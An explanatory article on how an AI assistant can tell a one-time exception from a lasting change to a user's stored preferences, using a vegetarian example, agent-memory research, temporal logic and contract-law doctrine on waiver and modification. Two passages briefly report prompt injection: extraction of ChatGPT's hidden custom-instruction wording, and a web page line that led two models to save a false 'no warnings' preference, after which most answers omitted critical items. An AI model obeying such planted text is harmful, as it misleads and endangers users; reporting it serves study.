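# One-Time Exceptions and Lasting Changes to the Values a User Has Set for an AI Assistant

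## What an assistant must decide when a request contradicts the profile

Users can state their preferences once to an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, which then applies them in later conversations. Some preferences are about tone or length, while others express what the user values, such as a vegetarian diet or a spending limit. Together, these preferences make up the user's profile, and each one is a setting. Eventually, users ask for something that contradicts one of their settings. The assistant must then work out whether the user is making a one-time exception or has changed the value for good.

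Suppose a user's profile contains the entry "I don't eat meat, for ethical reasons; never suggest meat dishes", and some weeks later the user writes "Give me a roast chicken recipe". The user may add a scope marker, a phrase that indicates how long the request should apply, such as "just this once" or "from now on I eat poultry". Without one, the request is unmarked, and the assistant must judge how long it applies from only the old entry and the new request.

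### How the profile reaches the model

On its own, a language model retains nothing between requests. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model combines it with the conversation so far and all or part of the profile, and the model answers from that combined text. The model therefore receives the entry about meat and the request for chicken together.

The profile can be stored in several places, the simplest being a box of custom instructions that the user fills in on a settings page. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, ChatGPT applies these to all chats immediately, and the box holds 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on most paid ones. Mistral's *Set custom instructions* describes a similar system, in which the instructions are added to the context of every task alongside the prompt, but changes affect only new tasks. When OpenAI introduced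 its version in 2023, Willison's *Prompt injected OpenAI's new Custom Instructions to see how it is implemented* shared the hidden wording that another user had extracted. In it, OpenAI told the model that it would see the profile in every conversation, that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests, and that it should consider how closely each request related to the profile before answering.

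With saved memory, the assistant writes some of the profile itself. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* lists dietary preferences among the things a user might ask ChatGPT to remember, and ChatGPT keeps such an entry until the user deletes it. But OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT decides which of the available information is relevant to a response, so a setting stored only in memory may be missing from the text ChatGPT reads when the user asks for the chicken.

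Agents that carry out longer tasks often work from something closer to a rules file. The robot assistant in *CarryOn* (2026) has one memory file per user, which the software copies into the prompt of the model that plans the robot's actions. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents a library of rules, each with its scope, conditions and exceptions, and selects the applicable ones at the start of every turn. A user can also store nothing and open a conversation with the sentence about meat, which then applies until the conversation ends.

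Only the user can edit custom instructions. Where the assistant can also edit the profile, a contradictory request calls for two decisions, one about the answer and one about the record, and different components can make them. *Jarvis* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that loads the profile into every decision but limits what gets saved to it. A separate decision model estimates the probability that the user has explicitly stated something lasting about themselves or told the assistant to remember it, and the software saves the information only if that probability is at least 0.8. "From now on I eat poultry" should meet that threshold, while a bare request for a chicken recipe should fall short and leave the entry about meat unchanged.

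Research on how models handle such conflicts is only a few years old. *Interpreting User Requests in the Context of Natural Language Standing Instructions* (Moghe, Xia and colleagues, 2023) introduced NLSI, a dataset of over 2,400 dialogues, each paired with a user's standing instructions. In one of its six categories, the request contradicts an instruction, as when a user who prefers a general practitioner asks for a gynaecologist. The prompt gave the current request priority, but GPT-4 produced exactly the right call to the booking software in at most 35% of these conflicts when it had to find the relevant instructions itself, compared with 70% when the researchers supplied them. The dataset tests only the current turn, so it does not address what should happen to the preference for a general practitioner afterwards.

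### Six readings of one request

The request for roast chicken could mean at least six things. They differ in what they imply for the setting, and the difference is easiest to see in how the assistant should respond when the user next writes "What should I cook for dinner?"

| Reading | What the user meant | At the next dinner request |
|---|---|---|
| Non-application | The setting never covered this request; the recipe is for a friend who eats meat | Suggest meatless dishes |
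| Exception | Chicken for this one meal | Suggest meatless dishes |
| Suspension | Chicken for a stated period, such as a week at a relative's house | Allow chicken until the week is over, then suggest meatless dishes |
| Standing exception | Chicken whenever a certain occasion comes round, such as Sunday lunch with the family | Suggest meatless dishes, unless the meal is Sunday lunch |
| Replacement | The user now eats poultry but no other meat | Allow chicken or turkey, never beef |
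| Removal | The user has given up the rule about meat altogether | Suggest any dish |

Standing exceptions, replacements and removals are amendments, which are lasting changes to the setting. A one-time exception or a suspension leaves the setting unchanged, so it can apply again later.

Non-application is easy to mistake for contradiction. The entry tells the assistant never to *suggest* meat dishes, so it does not apply when a user asks for roast chicken by name. An assistant that misses this may apply a setting to questions the user never had in mind. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) measures how such a setting can affect answers, using a benchmark of 100 everyday decisions. Two models summarised a web page that contained one line addressed to AI assistants, and both then saved "prefers very short answers and does not want warnings" as the user's own preference. Afterwards, 93% of Gemini 2.5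 Flash-Lite's answers and 84% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lacked a critical item. The user in that test had never stated the preference, but even a user who does like short answers has hardly agreed to go without a safety warning.

Suspensions arise most naturally in work with agents. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LifeFuse-Mem*, describe an agent whose user wants to confirm every external action. During one debugging session, the user tells it to skip the confirmations because everything runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes do no outside damage. The agent should comply for the session and go back to asking when it ends. Unlike an exception, a suspension therefore requires a way to tell when it is over.

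A standing exception is harder to distinguish from a replacement. "From now on I eat poultry" could go into the profile as a clause added to the old entry ("never suggest meat dishes, except poultry") or as a new entry in its place ("poultry is fine, other meat is not"). Either way, the assistant would suggest the same dinners tonight and next week. The difference matters if the user later gives up poultry. Deleting the added clause restores the original rule and its ethical reason, while deleting the new entry leaves no rule about meat at all. Wang and colleagues prevent some of this loss by giving each record in the profile a validity period and a link to any record it replaced. *CarryOn* simply replaces an attribute's old value with the new one. One of its logged updates ends with "diet: non-vegetarian" and a liking for ham and lettuce in sandwiches. For the next dinner, this has much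 the same effect as removing the old entry, although the profile still has a line about diet.

### Tonight's answer is the same

If a user asks for a recipe that contradicts the profile and the assistant complies, it gives the same recipe whether it treats the request as a one-time exception or a lasting change. The choice affects only later answers.

Most designs have the assistant comply with the request. In the voice assistant of the *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026), current requests take precedence over stored preferences, and Zhou and colleagues remind their agent that the user's current instructions outrank any rule it has learned. This order of precedence settles what to cook tonight, but not whether to change the profile, since an instruction can override a setting for one meal and leave it in place for later ones.

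The assistant can therefore sometimes delay the decision about the profile, and some products have moved in that direction. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT in 2024 saved memories only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that draws on many past conversations to revise what ChatGPT remembers, and in June 2026 it began rolling out a more capable version. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* describes an assistant that combines immediate and later updates. It accepts explicit edits during the dialogue, looks for further lasting instructions when a session ends, and can add preferences it has inferred if the evidence is consistent across sessions.

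Waiting helps because later requests add information. A user who asks for roast chicken on Monday and chicken curry on Thursday has told the assistant more than Monday's request alone. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), which traces how preferences change in records of real users' activity, leaves part of the judgement until the model answers, when it may promote a preference, keep it tentative, give it less weight or ignore it. The paper treats a short burst of interest as a passing episode unless later behaviour reinforces it.

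The assistant can't always postpone the decision. The user may ask "and what about tomorrow?" a minute after getting the recipe, and an assistant that also places the weekly grocery order may have to choose before it learns anything more. While the entry about meat stays in the profile, the assistant will also keep suggesting meatless dishes, just as it would if it had read the request as an exception. And if the user says "from now on" only in a conversation that the memory process never picks up, postponing the decision loses the one clear statement the user made.

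The assistant's other option is to ask the user. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026) labels the cases in its benchmark by a policy that could nearly serve as a general rule. Under this policy, the assistant should store preferences that are explicitly durable and not store instructions with an explicit scope. If it is unclear how long a preference should last, the assistant should ask, and if doubt remains, it should prefer the weaker commitment. For the unmarked chicken request, that presumably means giving the recipe and leaving the profile unchanged, though an assistant that asked about every recipe would soon annoy the user.

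### Two ways to get it wrong

An assistant can treat a one-time exception as a lasting change. A user asks for a chicken curry recipe "just this once", and a week later finds chicken curry at the top of a list of dinner ideas. Wang and colleagues call this memory drift, and give the example of a user who usually spends forty dollars on snacks and says "only sixty tonight", after which the system treats sixty as the usual budget. Zhao and colleagues call it temporary overwrite and distinguish it from ordinary forgetting. They teach the system a permanent fact, check that it can recall the fact, introduce a conflicting temporary value, and ask for the permanent fact again. The overwrite rate is the share of facts recalled at the first check for which the system now answers with the temporary value. However, their experiment labels each piece of information as permanent or temporary during training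 and again at the test, so it isolates the problem of storage and doesn't test the harder problem of working out which kind an unlabelled request is.

The reverse mistake is to treat an amendment as an exception. The user writes "from now on I eat poultry", gets the recipe, and a week later receives a list of lentil dishes. The user then has to repeat the change, perhaps every week. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) contains a test case where this mistake could occur. A user adds James Stewart to their favourites in the 67th session and changes the preference to Joan Crawford in the 103rd. The correct response afterwards recommends a Crawford film, but an assistant that treated the change as temporary would go back to recommending Stewart's films.

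An assistant that avoids mistaking exceptions for lasting changes tends to mistake more lasting changes for exceptions, and vice versa. The threshold of 0.8 in Jarvis keeps passing remarks out of the profile, but it will also keep out some real changes of mind that users express casually. How serious each mistake is depends on the setting, since an unwanted chicken curry matters less than a skipped confirmation. Contract law has long made a similar distinction between waiver, where a party gives up the right to insist on a term without changing it, and modification, where the parties agree to change the term.

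For a request with no marker, there are four main views of what the assistant should do:

- The latest instruction replaces the earlier one, so the request for chicken overrides the old entry from then on.
- An unmarked request is an exception, and the entry about meat applies again at the next dinner.
- Only a deliberate edit changes the profile, whatever the user asks for in conversation.
- Repeated exceptions add up to a change, so one chicken recipe leaves the entry standing and a dozen may not.

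## What the wording says about how long a change lasts

The four views disagree about requests without a scope marker, but the wording of such a request can still suggest how long a change should last. For example, neither "Give me a roast chicken recipe" nor "Give me some good chicken recipes" has a marker, but the plural makes the second sound more like a change of diet. An assistant should use such hints before it applies a general rule about unmarked requests.

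### Cues in the request

| Cue | Suggests an exception or a suspension | Suggests an amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope marker | "Chicken, just this once"; "I'm off the diet today"; "Fish is fine until Friday" | "From now on I eat poultry"; "I don't avoid fish any more" |
| Verb form | "I'm having fish tonight" | "I eat fish" |
| Object | "Give me a roast chicken recipe" | "Give me chicken recipes" |
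| Kind of message | "Put chicken in tonight's curry" | "Stop leaving chicken out of my curries" |

Scope markers are the strongest of these cues because a user who adds one has thought about how long the request should last. "Until Friday" sets an end date, while the less precise "for now" makes the change temporary without setting one.

Verb form is weaker evidence. English speakers use the simple present for habits ("I eat fish") and usually the progressive for a particular occasion ("I'm having fish tonight"). But a habit may not be new. A user who says "I do eat fish" may always have eaten it, and may be correcting an assistant that took "meat" to include fish. In that case the setting never covered fish, and nothing has changed. "I'm eating fish at the moment" describes a habit that the speaker expects to end, so it falls between a habit and a single occasion.

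A plural or generic object suggests that the user wants something for more than one dinner, though there are exceptions. For example, "ten chicken recipes for Saturday's party" is plural but concerns a single evening.

The last row contrasts requests for content with corrections of the assistant's conduct. A request for a recipe is over once the user has the recipe. A complaint about the assistant's behavior is usually about what it should do in future, because the user can't undo what it has already done. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, rely on this in MemPABench, a test environment for personal assistants. Their simulated users reveal their preferences about how the assistant should behave only by reacting to what it does. One permitted reaction is "I would prefer you refrain from interrupting my work with unsolicited updates". It contains no words about duration,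 but an assistant that sent another such update the next day would have misunderstood it.

### What "just this once" takes for granted

In linguistics, a presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted rather than asserts. A common test is to turn the sentence into a question and check what it still implies. "Can I have chicken just this once?" still implies that the speaker doesn't normally have chicken, and "Do you no longer avoid poultry?" still implies that the other person used to avoid it.

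A user who asks for an exception to their setting about meat "just this once" presupposes that the setting still applies, so the assistant learns that the setting stands as well as what to cook. If the user writes "I no longer avoid poultry", they presuppose only that the rule used to apply, and assert that it has ended. A user who writes "I eat poultry now, but I still don't eat beef" uses "still" to show that the change doesn't extend to beef.

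These phrases also show that the user remembers the rule. A bare request for roast chicken doesn't, since the user may have written the entry a year ago and forgotten it. Occasionally such a phrase implies a rule that isn't in the profile. Suppose the assistant has been suggesting salmon for months because it doesn't count fish as meat, and the user writes "Give me a salmon recipe, just this once". The user apparently thinks the entry covers fish, so the assistant has a reason to check before it suggests salmon again.

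### From markers to temporal scopes

To act on a marker, software needs a start and an end. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett (1999) developed a vocabulary for this in another field, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*. They studied the requirements engineers write for tools that automatically check whether a model of a system can ever break a stated rule. They divided each requirement into a pattern, which describes what must or must not happen, and a scope, which is the part of the system's run over which the pattern has to hold. "Never suggest meat dishes" fits their absence pattern, in which something does not occur within the scope.

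They distinguished five scopes, all of which have counterparts in what a user might write about poultry:

| Wording | Scope | When the assistant may suggest poultry |
|---|---|---|
| "I've always eaten poultry" | Global | At any time; the entry was too broad from the start |
| "Poultry is fine before Lent starts" | Before | Up to the start of Lent |
| "From now on I eat poultry" | After | From this message, with no end |
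| "Poultry is fine from today until Friday" | Between | From today up to Friday |
| "Poultry is fine until my anaemia clears up" | After-until | From this message until the user recovers, or indefinitely if that never happens |

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 requirements from at least 35 sources and found that 92% fitted their patterns. Those requirements came from fields such as avionics and communication protocols, so the figure doesn't show how well the scheme fits requests about dinner. The scheme is useful here because it makes explicit the choices that everyday wording leaves unstated.

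One choice is whether a scope includes its end point. Under one convention, a scope that runs between two states of the system includes the first state and stops just before the second. "Until Friday" would then exclude Friday, although many people who say it mean to include that day.

Scopes also differ in what happens if the end never comes. A "between" scope covers only stretches that reach their end, whereas an "after-until" scope continues without one. This matters for suspensions, such as permission for an agent to skip confirmations until a debugging session is over. The agent can't know in advance that anyone will declare the session over. If the user closes the laptop without doing so, the permission stays open, so a careful design would add a time limit that the user never mentioned.

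A standing exception needs a scope that can recur. "Between" also works for this, because it applies to every stretch from one event to the other. Under "Poultry is fine at Sunday lunch", poultry is allowed from the start of lunch to the end of it, every Sunday.

#### "From now on" and "just this once", step by step

Take "From now on I eat poultry" first. The assistant can translate it in four steps:

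1. Separate what the message changes from what it leaves alone. The old entry excludes all meat, and the message concerns only poultry, so the ban on beef and pork keeps its scope.
2. Find the start. The new arrangement begins with the message itself, so the reply may already contain chicken.
3. Look for an end. The message names none, so the permission has an "after" scope.
4. Rewrite the old ban on poultry so that it runs from the entry until the message.

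The result is short enough to write as a formula. Let E be the moment when the user writes the entry, C the moment when the user sends the new message, and P any moment at which the assistant offers poultry. The ban is then

□((E ∧ ¬C) → (¬P W C))

The square means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". W is the "weak until" operator, also used in *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a companion page with formulas for the patterns. The formula requires that once the user has written the entry, the assistant offers no poultry until the new message arrives, and none at all if it never arrives.

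A "before" scope would not suit the old ban, even though the ban applied before the message. *Property Specification Scopes*, another companion page, explains that a requirement counts as satisfied if the events that delimit its scope never occur. A ban that held only "before the user changes their mind" would then place no restriction on the assistant of a user who never does, even though that user would have the firmest objection to meat.

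"Just this once" begins in the same way, with a message that lifts the ban. The difference is that the phrase also supplies an end, namely the point at which the request is complete. Call that D. When D arrives, the ban starts again, just as it did when the user wrote the entry:

□(((E ∨ D) ∧ ¬C) → (¬P W C))

The only addition is "∨ D" ("or D"), which brings the ban back.

Choosing D takes some care because "once" could mean one message or one meal. If the assistant restored the ban as soon as it sent the recipe, it would balk at follow-up questions such as "What if I only have thighs?" or "What should I do with the leftovers?" It is therefore better to apply the exception to the whole meal. But if the software can't register that the meal is over, the ban never resumes, and the exception has the same effect as an amendment.

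### Permitting one thing leaves the rest open

A marker sets how long a departure lasts, but the assistant must also work out what the departure covers. The philosopher David Lewis showed in *A Problem about Permission* (1979) that this is harder with permissions than with commands. He imagined a game in which a master gives a slave commands and permissions. The sphere of permissibility is his name for the courses of events that are permissible at a given point in the game. At the start, the sphere contains every possible course of events. A command shrinks it in an obvious way, by removing those in which the slave disobeys.

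A permission has to enlarge the sphere, because it allows something that earlier commands had ruled out. For the permission to be true, the sphere must contain at least one course of events in which the slave does the permitted thing. Many courses of events meet this condition, but the permission doesn't specify which of them to add.

In the same way, "never suggest meat dishes" ruled out every future in which the assistant suggests meat, and the request for roast chicken allows some of them again. In one such future, the assistant provides a plain recipe tonight and nothing else changes. In others, it adds bacon, makes the gravy with beef stock, or suggests a steak next week. The user gets roast chicken in all of these futures, but if the assistant allowed them all, one request for a recipe would also permit the steak. If it allowed only the futures closest to the old rule, it would have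 to look for the recipe with the least chicken, which someone who asks for a roast doesn't want.

Lewis considered several ways to draw the line and was satisfied with none. Yablo took up the puzzle in *A Problem about Permission and Possibility* and argued that a theory of permission needs to explain what else becomes permissible when one thing does.

Scope markers help settle how long a change lasts, but not what else it covers. Suppose a user whose profile rules out meat for ethical reasons asks for a roast chicken recipe. "Just this once" excludes steak next week but not bacon tonight. "From now on I eat poultry" excludes both, but it doesn't settle whether the user wants unprompted chicken suggestions or whether the ethical reason still rules out battery-farmed birds. A sensible default is to allow what the request needs, keep the rest of the rule, and use the stated reason to judge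 unclear cases. That default excludes the bacon, because roast chicken doesn't need it and it would add a second animal to the meal.

### Two opposite inferences from silence

When a user asks for roast chicken without saying how long the change should last, one could naturally argue that the request is an exception, because anybody who wanted to change a lasting rule would have said so. But one could also argue that it is an amendment, since anybody who wanted only an exception would have added the three words "just this once."

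Both arguments have the same form, so logic alone can't decide between them. Each relies on an assumption about what speakers usually do. The first assumes that people who want a lasting change normally mark it, and the second that people who want an exception normally mark that. A version of Bayes' rule makes the dependence exact:

odds of a lasting change, given no marker = odds before considering the silence × (share of lasting changes that go unmarked ÷ share of exceptions that go unmarked)

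Suppose, for illustration, that one in five requests that contradict a setting is a lasting change, so the odds start at 1 to 4. If users mark 80% of their lasting changes and 20% of their exceptions, the odds for an unmarked request are multiplied by 0.2 ÷ 0.8 and fall to 1 to 16, or about 6%. If the two marking rates are swapped, the odds rise to 1 to 1, or 50%. If users mark both equally often, the estimate stays at 20%.

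It is harder to establish what users actually do. Li and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, write that users seldom state outright how they want an assistant to behave. If that also holds for changes of diet, users make many lasting changes without marking them as lasting, and the first argument is much weaker. However, lasting instructions may be rare. In *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test set for recognising lasting instructions, and only 38 of its 418 inputs were lasting. They chose this balance themselves, intending it to reflect ordinary conversation, and neither group counted how often users add a marker when they contradict a stored setting.

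The marking rates also depend on what users believe about the assistant. Someone who doesn't know that a profile exists, or has forgotten the entry about meat, has no reason to mark anything, so the assistant can't infer from an unmarked request how long the change should last. Someone who has learned that the assistant always goes back to the old rule will make sure to write "from now on" when they want a lasting change. The assistant's habit of going back can therefore make it more reliable over time to treat unmarked requests as one-time exceptions, at least for users who notice the habit.

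### When a marker misleads

**"From now on"** marks a clear start, but it may apply to this conversation or to all of them. Some users state the range, as in a test instruction used by Hong and colleagues that asks for every response "in the upcoming conversation" to begin with a particular letter. When they don't, the subject is a reasonable guide. "From now on I eat poultry" describes the user's diet, which doesn't change when a chat ends, while "From now on, answer in French" could easily belong to a single practice session. A preference may also apply to only one part of a user's life. In MemPABench, a user expressed a preference for handling one task at a time in a personal session. One memory system stored it under a general heading, and three of the four models tested then applied it at work.

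**"Always" and "never".** In Dwyer and colleagues' terms, these words belong to the pattern and leave the scope open, even though they sound permanent. A user who is roasting a chicken and writes "always baste it from the left, my oven is uneven" wants this throughout the task. "Always" means on every occasion, and the task determines which occasions count. "Always use metric units in this recipe" is equally absolute, but it stops applying when the recipe is finished.

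An assistant that saves such an instruction as a preference overstates it. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark of how an assistant's memory affects the variety of its answers, checks for this error. A judge compares each stored memory with the conversation behind it and rejects the memory if it turns a requirement for one task into a standing preference. In the benchmark's example, a user asks once for a code snippet in ANSI C, a standard version of the C programming language, and the memory wrongly records that the user prefers C examples in ANSI C. The judge has a separate label for memories that exaggerate a real preference, such as "loves poultry" for a user who said they sometimes eat it.

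Wording that marks a lasting change may appear in quoted text and have no bearing on the user's own values. In "My sister writes: 'from now on I eat poultry'. What should I cook for her?", the phrase "from now on" clearly marks a lasting change, but in the sister's diet. The same problem arises with a sentence that the user wants translated, or a line spoken by a character in a story. *MemBubble* gives a separate label to memories in which the view belongs to another person, the assistant or a fictional persona. A detector must therefore establish whose words they are as well as search for phrases, or it will confuse these cases with changes to the user's own values.

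### Two working detectors

Both of the following detectors look for lasting instructions, though their designers had different purposes.

Li and colleagues needed one to keep their simulated users from giving the game away. If a simulated user announced a rule for the future, the assistant wouldn't have to infer anything from reactions. A language model therefore checks the user's messages before the assistant receives them, and one of its instructions covers rules about the future. It flags a message only if a single sentence contains both of these:

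- a marker of generality, such as "from now on", "going forward", "always" or "all future";
- a directive, either an imperative or a phrase such as "I expect" or "I want".

"I expect all future correspondence to be written in complete, formal sentences" meets both conditions. The complaint about unsolicited updates is allowed because it has no marker of generality. The rule also exempts quoted text and negated sentences such as "I do not require a probability assessment". The two conditions don't quite cover every listed violation, since one is a request to "refine your process", which has no time marker. According to a separate line, a rule about a process also counts as a policy.

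An assistant that used this rule to update user profiles would miss some of the clearest changes of mind. Read literally, the rule would flag "From now on, suggest poultry" but not "From now on I eat poultry", which has the marker but no directive, since the user states a fact and leaves the assistant to work out what should change. The exemption for negation is a bigger problem, because people often lift a rule by negating it. "You don't need to avoid poultry any more" is a clear amendment, but it resembles the exempt examples. These gaps do little harm in a benchmark that only has to stop simulated users from dictating rules to an assistant.

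The other detector is part of *Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a system designed to keep models following early instructions as a conversation grows. Rhea stores lasting instructions in a separate memory and puts them at the front of the model's input on every turn. To find them, it first searches each message for wording such as "all future responses must". If it finds none, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, decides whether the message contains an instruction meant to last.

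The 2026 version of the system comes with the full prompt, which defines a global instruction as one that affects all subsequent responses, for instance in style, format, length or language. The prompt requires a yes-or-no answer. "All future answers must be less than 30 words" is a yes, as is a request to end every answer with a joke, while "Explain what is a poem?" is a no. The paper also contrasts "Keep all future answers under 200 words", which persists, with "Summarize this article in 200 words", which applies to one task. Both include a length limit, so the classifier has to identify which responses the limit covers.

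The classifier found 34 of the 38 lasting instructions (89%) among the 418 test inputs. It also wrongly flagged 21 of the other 380, so 62% of the inputs it flagged were lasting. Its overall accuracy was 94%, but a classifier that flagged nothing would have scored 91%. The result is still respectable for such a small model. The inputs came from a collection of instructions about the form of an answer, so the test doesn't show how the classifier would handle "From now on I eat poultry", which describes a diet.

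A correct "yes" would solve only part of the problem, because Hong and colleagues describe how their system adds instructions to its memory but not how it removes them. After a user says "From now on I eat poultry", the model would receive both that sentence and the older "never suggest meat dishes" on every turn, and would have to infer each time that the newer instruction had narrowed the older one.

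## How contract law separates waiving a term from changing it

Courts have long had to decide whether a departure from a contract's terms was temporary or permanent. For example, a buyer who accepts a late delivery without objecting may be excusing that one delay or giving up the delivery date permanently, and the parties may later disagree about which.

### Waiver and modification

A modification changes the contract itself. The *Sales and Leases Outline*, a guide to US commercial law, explains that both parties have to agree to it. A waiver needs only one party, who intentionally gives up a right they know they have. The traditional common law also required consideration for a modification, meaning each side had to give something in return for the change. If a buyer agreed halfway through a contract to pay more for the same goods, the seller couldn't enforce the promise.

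Once the parties modify a contract, the old term is gone, and neither can bring it back alone. A waived term stays in the contract, so the party who waived it may be able to insist on it again later, though they can't complain about the lapse they allowed.

### Section 2-209 of the Uniform Commercial Code

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute that US states enact with small variations. Its Article 2 covers sales of goods, and section 2-209 of that article covers changes to sales contracts. The New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* gives New York's text, which has been in force in its current form since June 2026. The latest revision changed only subsection (2), on contracts that require changes in writing. Subsections (1), (4) and (5) have the same wording in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver*.

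Subsection (1) removes the need for consideration, so an agreed change binds both parties even if only one of them benefits. But under the drafters' official comments, available in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, both parties must still act in good faith, and a party can't enforce a change that it extorted without a legitimate commercial reason. A market shift that turns the contract into a loss may count as such a reason.

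Subsection (4) covers changes that fail on a formality. Suppose the contract requires a signed document for any change, and the parties agree on a new date by phone. The agreement fails as a modification, but it "can operate as a waiver". According to the comments, a clause requiring signed changes shouldn't remove all the other legal effects of the parties' later conduct.

**Subsection (5)** lets a party retract a waiver that affects the "executory portion" of the contract, the part still to be performed, by giving the other party reasonable notice that it will again require strict performance. It can't retract the waiver if doing so would be unjust because the other party has materially changed its position in reliance on it.

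### One late delivery out of ten

Suppose a restaurant orders ten deliveries of plates, due on the 1st of each month from January to October. In late February the seller asks for an extra week for the third delivery. The restaurant agrees, and the plates arrive on 8 March. The due dates for the other seven deliveries depend on what the restaurant agreed to.

| What the restaurant agreed to | Deliveries four to ten | How the restaurant gets the 1st back |
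|---|---|---|
| "The 8th is fine this time" (waiver for one delivery) | Due on the 1st | It already has it |
| "The 8th is fine for now" (waiver for future deliveries as well) | The 8th is acceptable until the restaurant gives notice | By reasonable notice, unless the seller's reliance makes that unjust |
| "Let's make it the 8th from now on", and the seller agrees (modification) | Due on the 8th | Only with the seller's agreement |

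In all three cases, the third delivery is settled, because the seller has performed that part of the contract on the terms the restaurant allowed, and subsection (5) lets the restaurant retract a waiver only for parts not yet performed.

Under the waiver for future deliveries, the fourth delivery arrives on 8 April, and the waiver still covers it. On 10 April the restaurant writes that it needs the remaining deliveries on the 1st. The next is due in three weeks, and if that gives the seller enough time, the original date applies again to deliveries five to ten. But if the seller has already booked a slower and cheaper carrier for May and June and can't cancel, a court might find it unjust to enforce the 1st for those two months. The statute doesn't specify what happens then, but a sensible result would be to restore the original date from the seventh delivery, so that it applies to the last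 four.

If the restaurant and seller had agreed by phone to change the date to the 8th permanently, but their contract required signed changes, the failed modification could still count as a waiver under subsection (4). The restaurant could then return to the 1st by giving notice, even though both parties had meant the change to last.

### Suspended rights in English law

English courts developed a similar rule for cases where one party leads the other to believe it won't enforce a right for the time being. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Hughes v Metropolitan Railway Company* (1877). On 22 October 1874 a landlord gave his tenant, a railway company, six months' notice to repair some houses in London. If the company missed the deadline, he could end the lease. On 28 November the company suggested he might buy the lease, and proposed to put off the repairs until it heard from him.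 His solicitors began negotiating without objecting to the delay. On 31 December they rejected the company's price of £3,000 and invited a new offer, but none came. The company finished the repairs in mid-June, almost two months after the original deadline, and the landlord tried to end the lease.

The Lords ruled for the company. Lord Cairns held that the landlord had led it to suppose that his strict rights would be "kept in suspense, or held in abeyance" during the negotiation. It made no difference that he hadn't meant to mislead anyone. The six months restarted on 31 December, so even the 37 days between the notice and the company's letter didn't count. But the landlord was still entitled to his repairs. Lord Blackburn adopted an earlier judge's explanation that a strict waiver would have cancelled the notice, but here the court only stopped the landlord from using the original deadline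 to end the lease.

*Central London Property Trust Limited v High Trees House Limited* (King's Bench Division, 1947) concerned a rent reduction with no stated end. In 1937 a company leased a block of flats for 99 years at £2,500 a year. The war left most of the flats empty, and in January 1940 the landlord confirmed in writing that it would halve the rent to £1,250, backdated to the beginning of the lease. By early 1945 the flats were full, and that September the landlord's receiver demanded the full rent. As a test case, he sued for £625, the difference for the last two quarters of 1945.

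The tenant argued that the reduction applied for all 99 years. Mr Justice Denning disagreed. He held that the landlord's promise was binding even though the tenant had given nothing in return, but that both sides had understood it as a temporary measure while the flats were only partly let. Once they filled up, the full rent was due again. The promise had no stated end date, so Denning inferred one from the reason for the reduction. He mentioned that such an arrangement might end only on notice, but didn't base his decision on that.

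The House of Lords clarified the rule about notice in *Tool Metal Manufacturing Company Ltd v Tungsten Electric Company Ltd* (1955). A company had suspended its right to certain payments under a licence. In March 1946 it claimed them again in a lawsuit, and it later sought £84,050 for the period from January 1947 to January 1950. Viscount Simonds held that the 1946 claim was sufficient notice, even though it named no date for the payments to resume and the company denied at the time that it had agreed to any concession. The other side had nine months to adjust, which was ample. He also warned against supposing, especially in business dealings, that "mere acts of indulgence" tend to create rights.

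### The same distinctions in a profile

A user who writes "Give me a roast chicken recipe, just this once" is like the restaurant that accepts the 8th "this time". The exception ends with that dinner, so the user doesn't have to retract it or remind the assistant about the entry.

"From now on I eat poultry" corresponds to a modification. It removes the exclusion of poultry from the entry, and the exclusion stays removed unless the user asks to restore it.

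A waiver for future deliveries is closer to an open-ended suspension, such as "I'm off the diet for now". The setting survives, but the assistant doesn't apply it until the user ends the suspension. *Tool Metal* suggests that the user shouldn't need any special wording to end it. Someone who writes "Why is there chicken on this list? I don't eat meat" has been clear enough, even if they have forgotten that they relaxed the rule.

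*High Trees* is useful for suspensions that have a reason but no end date. Suppose the user writes "I'm staying with my aunt, who cooks chicken every night, so put it in the meal plan". The assistant should treat the permission as ending with the visit, because the visit is the reason for it. Denning had evidence of when the flats filled up, but an assistant that can't see the user's calendar would have to ask when the visit ends.

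*Hughes* also raises a question about settings that involve a count. A user who has asked for help going thirty days without meat might suspend the plan after twelve days for a wedding. The count could then resume from twelve or restart at zero. The Lords restarted the landlord's notice period to give the tenant a fair amount of time for the repairs. That reason doesn't apply here, and most users would probably rather keep their twelve days.

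A situation like the one in subsection (4) also arises when a user writes "From now on I eat poultry" to an assistant that can't edit their custom instructions. The lasting change fails because the profile stays the same, but the assistant can still allow poultry for the rest of the conversation. It should also tell the user that the old entry is still in place. Otherwise the assistant will go back to lentils in the next conversation, and the user won't know why.

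### Where the analogy breaks down

A contract has two parties with competing interests, whereas a profile has one author. The assistant loses nothing if the user starts eating poultry, so the user has no reason to seek its consent or offer it something in return. The rule against extorted changes mostly doesn't apply either, though it could matter if the company behind the assistant profits from a change. For example, a company that earns commission on grocery orders has an interest in persuading users to raise their spending limits.

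In a contract, the main legal difference between waiver and modification is whether one party can return to the old term without the other's consent. That difference disappears for a user's settings because there is no second party. The user can always return to the old setting alone, whether they made an exception or an amendment. The only remaining difference is whether the old setting applies again if the user says nothing more.

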